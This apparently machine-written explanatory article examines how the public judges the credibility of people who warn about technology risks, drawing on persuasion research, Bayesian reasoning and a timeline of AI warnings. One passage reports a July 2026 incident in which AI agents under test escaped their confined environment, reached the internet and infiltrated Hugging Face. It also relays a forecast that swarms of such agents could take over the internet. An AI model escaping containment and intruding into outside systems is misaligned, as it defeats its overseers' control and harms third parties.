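# How the credibility of public figures who warn about technology risks is assessed

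## What makes a warner credible, and who has been warning?

A warner is a person who publicly says that a technology is or may become dangerous. Leo Szilard and other physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned about it in 1945. The biologist Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, and the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about nanotechnology, genetics and robotics in a 2000 essay. Since 2023 the most prominent warners have spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), and several of them run the companies that build it. Few members of the public can test these claims, so they decide how much weight a claim deserves by looking at the person who makes it.

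### Why laypeople judge the speaker

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a warning of this kind in September 2026. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models. His warning drew on a July 2026 incident involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

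A newspaper reader can learn that the break-in happened, but it is much harder to tell whether it supports the forecast, because that depends on how the agents worked and how fast their abilities are growing, and the companies hold much of the evidence. The forecast was also about the future, so nobody could check it against the outcome before deciding whether to slow down. Experts disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea.

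Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, describe how people who cannot find out what is true ask whom to believe instead. They then risk trusting an expert who is honestly mistaken, for example after seeing only preliminary results, or one who misleads them on purpose, for example because of a commercial interest. On this account, sensible trust includes some vigilance against both.

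### Credibility and reliability

Perceived credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker, whether or not the speaker is right. Reliability is how often a speaker's claims of a given kind turn out to be true. A survey can measure perceived credibility quickly, but measuring reliability requires a series of claims with known outcomes. The kind of claim matters because an engineer who is nearly always right about today's software may have no record of forecasting disasters.

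The dispute over leaded petrol shows that perceived credibility can differ from reliability. For decades from the 1920s, Robert Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead and health. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, and maintained that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had earlier measured the age of the Earth, argued that industry had raised those amounts about a hundredfold. Many specialists in lead poisoning dismissed Patterson as an outsider, and in 1971 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, left him off its panel on lead in the air. Later measurements supported Patterson, although Kehoe had been seen as the more credible on lead in the body for most of that time.

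Scientists worry about a similar gap between how the public and their peers judge them. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, defines credibility as how highly a lay audience regards scientists' assertions, and contrasts it with objectivity, which only a scientist's peers can assess. A warner can therefore be well regarded by one group but not the other.

### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

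Researchers break trust in a speaker into three qualities. Expertise is knowing the subject, integrity is being honest, which for a scientist includes keeping to professional standards, and benevolence is caring about the good of others. Aristotle held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Modern researchers arrived at much the same three qualities when they studied trust between supervisors and employees. Many of them call expertise "ability", as does *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic.

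Hendriks and colleagues turned the trio into a questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, or METI ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge). Respondents rate a speaker on seven-point scales between pairs of opposite adjectives. Six pairs measure expertise (such as competent–incompetent and experienced–inexperienced), four measure integrity (such as honest–dishonest) and four measure benevolence (such as moral–immoral and considerate–inconsiderate). The researchers gave an initial 18 pairs to 237 people who had read an invented science blog, then sorted the pairs into groups using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together. Answers from a second sample of 345 students confirmed the three groups. The researchers dropped four pairs that fitted badly, among them reliable–unreliable, impartial–partial and unselfish–selfish. The finished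 METI therefore has no item directly about bias or self-interest, which limits its use for assessing warners whose critics accuse them of either.

A third study tested whether readers judge the three qualities separately. Hendriks and colleagues showed 137 people a short blog entry about neurology, followed by six descriptions of possible authors. Each description made the author look good or bad on one quality. The table gives the average ratings, where 7 is the most trustworthy.

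| Description of the possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student in the early semesters, with a side job in gastronomy | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Professor of neurology with an international reputation | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Neurologist whom colleagues reported for withholding contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Neurologist who pledges to publish all study data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
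| Neurologist facing an accusation of releasing a drug for profit without adequate safety research | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Neurologist who wants research to benefit all of society | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

Each quality's rating changed most when the description targeted that quality, so readers do tell the three apart. But they also let one judgement affect the others. The neurologist with the profit motive scored as low for integrity as the one who had hidden findings, although the description mentioned no deceit. His expertise rating also fell, but much less. The text was the same every time, so the ratings changed without any change in its accuracy.

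The participants were mostly young, female and highly educated. Each saw all six descriptions, which probably sharpened the contrasts. Hendriks and colleagues add that they measured how trustworthy people find an author, not whether people would then follow that author's advice.

A much larger survey, by the project Trust in Science and Science-Related Populism (TISP), uses four qualities. It questioned 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, Mede, Cologna and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not use the METI because it does not measure openness, which they describe as willingness to take feedback, be transparent and consider other views. Respondents answered three questions about each quality on five-point scales, with end points such as "very dishonest" and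 "very honest".

The main paper, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, reports average scores for scientists of 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. About 78% of respondents thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists honest and 42% thought scientists pay attention to others' views. Comparisons between countries need care because the statistical checks did not establish that a given score means the same thing everywhere. German surveys show a similar order. According to *An anchor in troubled times*, 71% of respondents in November 2020 agreed that scientists deserve trust because they are experts, 64% because they work by rules and standards, and 45% because they do research in the public interest.

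The gap between perceived competence and other qualities is wider for AI scientists than for scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed 1,716 US adults in February 2025. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, against 3.91 for scientists in general, and 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56. A warner who publicly breaks with the profession may be rated differently. The lower trustworthiness score still matters, because moral judgements seem to count for more on disputed subjects. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that perceived competence raised trust about equally across occupations, while perceived morality was more strongly linked to trust in scientists who work on contentious, publicly debated topics.

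### Who warns, and what audiences know about them

Questionnaires usually describe a stranger in a few lines. Audiences meet real warners in particular roles, and each role comes with its own information.

A founder or chief executive is the easiest warner to look up. Audiences know the company, often use its products, and can read years of the speaker's interviews and essays. They also know that the speaker profits from the technology, and people disagree about how that affects the warning's credibility. They cannot see the internal testing the speaker relies on.

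Some warners invented the technique that others now develop. The best-known example in AI is Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. A prize gives people strong evidence of expertise even if they haven't read the research. But prizes like this are given for knowledge of how a technique works, and a warning usually also depends on how companies, governments and criminals will behave once they have it.

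An audience typically knows nothing about a departing employee before the resignation. Jacob Coxon, for example, was 27 when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. Readers can infer from this that he had access to inside information and some technical skill. They can also see that he gave up a job, though it is unclear what that proves. The former employer normally keeps the documents that would confirm or refute a departing employee's account.

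Most people don't know of any outside scientists, meaning those who hold a university post and don't work for the companies they criticise. Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025), in *They never appear on TV*, asked 2,000 people in Germany and South Africa to name up to three living scientists from their own country who regularly appear in the media. Most named nobody, even though some experts in both countries had become nationally known during the pandemic. When an outside scientist warns of a danger, most listeners therefore know only the scientist's title and institution. Rödder and colleagues also distinguish scientists' reputation among other scientists from their prominence in the media. They cite research on Italian coverage of the pandemic in which the most visible scientists tended to have low academic reputations, so frequent media appearances are poor evidence of what colleagues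 think.

Audiences know a celebrity's face, voice and perhaps private life, but little of this bears on expertise. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale technology risks, published a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the musician will.i.am signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio.

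One person can fill several roles. Hinton is an inventor who also left a job at Google. Bengio is an inventor and a university professor. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, runs a competing AI company and is famous well beyond technology. The role an audience has in mind can determine which of the three qualities it doubts.

### AI warnings from March 2023 to September 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month Bengio published an essay on how AI systems could escape human control.

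On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three frontier AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In July Bengio and Amodei testified about AI risks before a US Senate subcommittee.

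Amodei returned to the subject on 26 January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's imminent risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or halt it for a time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some later coverage described this as a call for a slowdown, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote. On 3 June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the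 US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Coxon announced his departure on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*.

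That Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they can verify compliance.

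Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk quoted it on X with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the March 2023 pause letter. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and that the details still needed work.

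## How do audiences decide whether to believe a speaker?

After Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, a reader who found it convincing could hardly tell whether they had been persuaded by the argument or by the four well-known names behind it. Psychologists separate the two effects by giving different people the same text under different names.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on disputed questions, each attributed at the end to an author or publication. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first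 atomic bombs, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five days earlier, about 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

Hovland and Weiss counted the readers who moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those who moved away from it. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, across 244 readings by the 61 students who attended every session. For the submarine article it was 36% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s. Students answered factual questions about the articles equally well whichever name they saw, so those who distrusted a source had still learned the content but were less likely to move towards the article's conclusion.

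Four weeks later the difference had gone. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen to about 12%, and net agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the argument but no longer thought of the person who had made it. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the sleeper effect. One later series of seven replications failed to produce it, but other researchers have found it under particular conditions, mainly when the message is strong and people forget their reason for distrusting it. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that they think of both together. That probably describes Hinton or Amodei on AI better than it describes a departing employee whose name most readers soon forget.

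The experiment had no version without a named source, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made the message more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. The effect of trust is also hard to isolate with real sources, because people who trust a newspaper may simply know it better or share its politics. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, "24hr Nation", and giving 2,497 Americans different short descriptions of it. Some read that it had won an award for independence and met every standard of a media-checking service. Others read that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism and violated basic standards. The negative description lowered trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale, and about half of that effect remained some six days later. Opinions on the issues the outlet wrote about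 changed much less consistently.

### Suspecting a motive and suspecting one-sided knowledge

Audiences also consider why a speaker is saying something. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly describes an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) in which a criminal argued for either stronger law enforcement or leniency. He was persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement, against his own interest, but persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency.

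*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists eight other studies with a similar pattern: speakers who contradicted what listeners expected of them generally came across as more honest and more expert, and changed more minds. Not every experiment found this. A later study also compared these reluctant speakers with neutral ones, which most of the early experiments had not done properly. Both reluctant and neutral speakers were more persuasive than biased speakers, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Speaking against one's interest therefore seems to remove the disadvantage of appearing biased, but there is weaker evidence that it makes a speaker more believable than a neutral one.

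Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners suspect. As Wood describes the study, participants read about a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor spoke in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that the lawyer had earlier worked with environmental interests, others with industrial ones. Some were told that the crowd consisted of company workers, others that it consisted of environmentalists and business people who lived off tourism.

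Participants thought that a candidate with an environmentalist past was sincere but saw only one side, a suspicion Wood calls knowledge bias. When the candidate argued for protecting the river to a crowd that wanted to hear it, participants judged the candidate insincere. They suspected reporting bias, meaning that the speaker might know the truth but had a reason not to say it. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive than the same speech from a candidate whose past or audience suggested the opposite position.

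People can disbelieve a speaker they consider honest. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argue that many earlier researchers missed this by treating bias and untrustworthiness as one thing, and that each affects credibility separately. Critics of people who warn about AI make both accusations. They say that a chief executive wants rules that hurt competitors, which is a charge of reporting bias, or that a safety researcher has spent years among people with the same fears, which is a charge of knowledge bias. Evidence of sincerity answers only the first charge. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for instance, may help to show that he meant what he wrote, but not that he had weighed both sides.

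A suspected bias matters more when the speaker is an expert. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to judge the value of used cars from the estimates of others who had examined them. These informants were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and some knew more about cars than others. Participants corrected for friendship, and they corrected more when the informant was an expert, presumably because people who would ignore an amateur's estimate have nothing to correct. If the same holds for warnings, audiences should care more about the possible motives of an AI researcher like Geoffrey Hinton than about those of a musician like will.i.am.

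### When people weigh the speaker and when the arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is the most widely used account of when a speaker's characteristics affect persuasion. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments in a message. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the central route to persuasion, in which they respond to the quality of the arguments. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's status or charm.

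In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested how students responded to a proposal for a compulsory final-year exam. Some heard that it might start the following year, and others that it would not start for ten years. Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the strength of the arguments. The rest responded mainly to whether the proposal came from a Princeton professor or from a local high school class.

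*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) developed a similar theory and tested it with messages that students did not already agree with. A university administrator, who had earlier either praised students or called them immature, argued that the university should switch from two terms to three. The 80 Toronto students were told that the change would come in either 1981 or 1985. Students given the later date moved 4.68 points on a 15-point scale towards the position of a likeable administrator who gave one argument, but only 2.18 points towards that of an unlikeable one who gave five. Students given the earlier date moved 2.78 points towards the likeable administrator's position and 3.73 towards the unlikeable one's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

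Chaiken's larger experiment, with 183 students in Massachusetts, gave weaker support. As predicted, students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to the administrator's likeability, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. About ten days later, students who had been persuaded by the likeable administrator on a topic that did not concern them had lost over a third of their change of opinion, while those who had expected to discuss the topic had kept theirs.

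Most people probably take the peripheral route with technology warnings, because they come across the warning in a headline, the harm seems years away, and they have no decision to make about it. Being unable to judge the arguments is an even bigger obstacle than lacking the motivation to do so. Chaiken's students could judge a three-term calendar from their own experience of university, whereas a parent who is very worried about AI still cannot work out whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Concern may lead the parent to read more, but they still have to trust somebody on the central technical question. If they think hard, they can treat a speaker's position as evidence, and ask what this person is able to know and what they stand to gain. Legislative staff with technical advisers, and engineers who work on AI themselves, are better placed to judge the arguments directly.

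The model does not always predict correctly where a speaker's name will matter. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess expected their invented outlet's reputation to matter most on an unfamiliar subject, so they tested it on short-time work, a scheme in which the state tops up wages when companies cut hours. The outlet's reputation made no detectable difference there. It made some difference on gun control and tariffs, where Americans already had firm party loyalties, and mostly for conservative arguments from the outlet with the good reputation. They call their findings mixed. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will believe a warning from a trusted speaker just because they know little about the subject.

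### How the listener's own views enter

Listeners' existing opinions affect how they judge a speaker. Hovland and Weiss asked their students whether an article's facts justified its conclusion. Among students who already agreed with the conclusion, 71.7% said yes when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 51.2% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Among those who had not agreed beforehand, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. In that experiment, prior agreement affected students' answers about as much as the source did.

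Listeners' existing views can also affect how they interpret a fact about the speaker. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) studied how people judge researchers whose topic affects them personally. They showed 314 people in Germany a funding proposal for research on how colleagues treat queer employees. The researcher mentioned being homosexual in one version and not being homosexual in the other. Participants with very favourable attitudes to LGBTQ people placed more trust in the researcher who mentioned being homosexual. Participants with less favourable attitudes trusted both about equally, but expected that researcher's findings to be less credible.

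A repeat of the study, with 307 people and a research proposal about attitudes to vegans, produced the full reversal. Participants who liked veganism trusted a vegan researcher more than a non-vegan one, and participants who disliked it trusted the vegan researcher less. They judged the whole field of research the same way. Their comments suggest that most did not realize their own sympathies were involved. Of the comments on the researcher's personal involvement, 48% were negative and 17% positive, and the most common complaint was bias. The effects were modest, and most participants were women with a university background. The researcher, Dr. Lohr, had not yet reported any findings, so participants were not reacting to an unwelcome result.

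Evidence from Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, suggests that stating one's values is riskier for a speaker than having a personal stake. The researchers showed 494 Americans a slide from an invented scientist's talk about Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may interfere with hormones. In some versions the scientist concluded that BPA was harmful, and in others that it was not. Some versions also said that the scientist put economic growth or public health first.

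No group trusted the scientist more for stating values, not even participants who shared them. Trust fell by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when the scientist said that growth came first, and by 0.46 when the scientist said that health came first. The loss depended on whether the conclusion suited the stated values. Among participants who themselves put health first, trust fell by 0.92 points when the scientist declared the same priority and then found harm, but hardly at all when the scientist then found no harm. In a further experiment with 482 people, in which the scientist recommended a policy, putting growth first clearly reduced trust, but putting health first did not reduce it overall.

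Elliott and colleagues found that participants trusted a scientist 1.33 points more for concluding that BPA was harmful than for concluding that it was safe. This difference was larger than the average loss of trust when the scientist stated either priority. People may assume that industry pressures scientists to reassure the public, and so see a warning as braver. This may not apply to AI, where some of the most prominent warnings come from the industry. The samples were also younger and more liberal than the American public, and Elliott and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

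### How much a warning should change a belief

Many of these findings concern one underlying question, which is how much a given speaker's warning tells the listener about the danger. Probability theory has an exact answer, known as Bayes' rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds that the danger is real before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

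Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a speaker with nothing to gain or lose would warn with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1, by honest mistake, if it were not. Hearing the warning multiplies the listener's odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

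Now suppose the speaker profits from warning, and would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the same warning raises belief only to 14%. A speaker who would suffer for warning might do so with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The ratio is then 20, and belief rises to 69%. The table also shows how strongly the listener should believe in the danger if the speaker could have warned but stayed silent. All the probabilities are illustrative.

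| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% | 6% |

A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it, but it is still evidence unless the speaker would be equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real. Warnings from speakers who lose by giving them are the most informative. However, less can be learned from these speakers' silence than from anyone else's, because they would often keep quiet about a real danger too.

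The formula also treats reporting bias and knowledge bias alike. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 could describe a cynic who wants publicity or a sincere person who sees danger everywhere. Both would often warn when there was no danger, and their reasons for doing so do not affect the ratio. Proof that a warner is sincere should therefore raise belief only as far as it makes a false alarm less likely. Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the warners did not all rely on the same source.

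Two listeners can agree on how credible a speaker is and still disagree about the danger. After the warning from the speaker with no stake, a listener who initially thought the danger had a 1% chance of being real should raise that to about 7%, and one who started at 50% should raise it to 89%. Both would be reasoning correctly, so continued disagreement after a credible warning is not in itself a sign of prejudice.

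### Where human judgement departs from the formula

People adjust for a speaker's motives in the right direction more often than by the right amount. They give less weight to speakers with something to gain, as the formula requires, and they correct more for an expert's loyalties than for an amateur's. But in the comparison of reluctant, neutral and biased speakers, reluctant speakers did no better than neutral ones, even though a reluctant warner deserves much more belief under the illustrative numbers.

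Listeners also count their prior views twice. In Bayes' formula, those views belong in the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio should depend only on how the speaker would behave. Participants in Altenmüller and colleagues' experiments also let their attitudes change their estimate of the speaker. A listener has some reason to think less of a person who says something very probably false, but that cannot explain these results, because Dr. Lohr had made no claim about what the research would find.

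Some people judge a warning by traits of the speaker that have no bearing on the danger. Whether an administrator likes students has almost nothing to do with whether a university should have three terms, yet in Chaiken's study it swayed the students who had the least reason to think about the question. Participants also rated the likeable administrator as more expert and less biased, so people can mistake a pleasant manner for knowledge. They may likewise doubt a warning because the speaker is awkward or abrasive.

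Finally, people forget who told them things. Somebody who sensibly raised their belief to 14% after hearing from a speaker with a motive has no reason to change it a month later if nothing new has happened. If the sleeper effect occurs, their belief will rise anyway as they forget the motive. How well people remember a speaker depends partly on the kind of statement. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 7,510 people and finds that people remember who expressed an opinion better than who stated a fact. Mirny and Spiller think this is because an opinion tells people more about the person who holds it. Readers should therefore remember the source of a forecast such as Amodei's, which is plainly his own judgement, for longer than the source of a factual claim in the same essay. They are more likely to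 go on believing the factual claim after forgetting who made it.

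## Do people discount warnings from founders who profit from the technology?

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman profit from the technology they warn about, and most of their audience knows it. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that a speaker's money, career prospects or reputation depend on which conclusion people accept. Experiments on conflicts of interest have used scientists and economists as the speakers, not founders, but they still give an idea of how much a known conflict reduces credibility and whether people doubt only the speaker or also the claim.

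### What a known stake costs

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American students a series of scientific claims that were probably unfamiliar to them. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence, which might say that the study had no control group, that Martinez had fabricated data, or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge the claim, not the researcher. Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table shows how many points each kind of extra sentence took off the average rating.

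| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data on this subject | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Other researchers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The researcher's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

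Doubts about competence had no reliable effect. The other four sentences all lowered belief, by amounts too similar to rank. People therefore do discount a claim because of a conflict of interest, about as much as they do because of a flaw in the study. That discount seems too large, since a study without a control group shows very little, while a paid consultant's study may still be sound. But participants knew nothing else about these claims, so a single critical sentence probably influenced them more than it would on a subject as widely discussed as AI.

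Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 US adults and two groups of academic economists. Respondents rated how much they believed a published finding, then learned something about its author and reported how that changed their belief. On average, a conflict of interest lowered trust in the finding by 28%. For findings in economics, the drop was 34% among the public and 25% among leading economists.

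The size of the payment made a fairly small difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced readers' trust in the author by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. If the same holds for founders, a fortune in company shares may do little more damage than a modest fee. Control over the evidence mattered more. When a credit card company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper before release, trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey. When the company gave up that right, economists' trust rose, but the public's barely changed. Founders who warn about AI often rely on internal tests that their own companies control, so giving outsiders access to those tests might improve their credibility more than assurances of sincerity.

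The exact percentages may be inaccurate because respondents knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, and because Barrios and colleagues converted verbal answers into numbers by their own rule, counting "somewhat" as 20% and "seriously" as 50%.

Readers are right to apply some discount. In a standard model, which Barrios and colleagues adapt, a good study has an 80% chance of a positive result when an effect is real and a 5% chance when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 16. If bias turns 30% of would-be negative results positive, an illustrative figure, those chances rise to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, and the ratio drops to about 2.6. A reader who initially thought the effect had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to 64% after a positive result from the unbiased study, but to 22% after one from the biased study. Actual bias varies a great deal. Barrios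 and colleagues reviewed medical meta-studies from 1998 to 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that benefit the sponsor.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also raise trust. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, cites research that links doctors' disclosures to lower trust, but also research in which patients took a disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) argues that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear. Newspapers, by contrast, usually mention a founder's stake in half a sentence.

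In most of these experiments, the audience could tell which conclusion would benefit the speaker. A consultant to a foot powder company, for example, gains if the powder looks good. A founder who says that his product could cause a catastrophe seems to be speaking against his interest, and audiences mostly don't discount speakers who do that. In Barrios and colleagues' survey, a Republican donor who found that access to abortion raises women's earnings lost no trust overall. So anyone who discounts a founder's warning as self-serving has to explain how the founder benefits from it.

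### Three ways a warning could pay

Critics have suggested that founders' warnings about their own technology advertise the product, distract the public from present harms, or lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they govern.

The crude version of the advertising explanation is that software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing office work. Garance Burke of the Associated Press gave a more careful version on 27 September 2026, in a story that ran as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In Burke's account, the companies saw Jacob Coxon's resignation as a chance to highlight their own safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed capital before selling shares to the public. This could be true without anyone lying, because a company can believe in a danger and still notice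 that talking about it makes the company look responsible.

Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a research centre in Berkeley. She said in the same story that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, had again drawn attention away from dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Burke's list of less comfortable subjects also includes surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres.

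In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He made a similar accusation the day after Amodei's September 2026 essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. If they did not simply slow down, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

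Vice-President JD Vance said on 14 September that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he did not name a company or explain what it would gain. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said Anthropic and OpenAI have grown large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, which would let them prevent competition.

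Each explanation has consequences that someone could look for.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right | What one would expect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Investors welcome the warnings, other sellers of AI copy them, and they start when the company needs money | Warnings cost the company money or goodwill, most sellers avoid them, and they are older than the company |
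| Distraction | Concern about present harms falls as talk of extinction spreads | People worry about both |
| Regulatory capture | The proposed rules weigh most on rivals | The proposed rules weigh most on the company that proposes them |

### Whether the warnings pay

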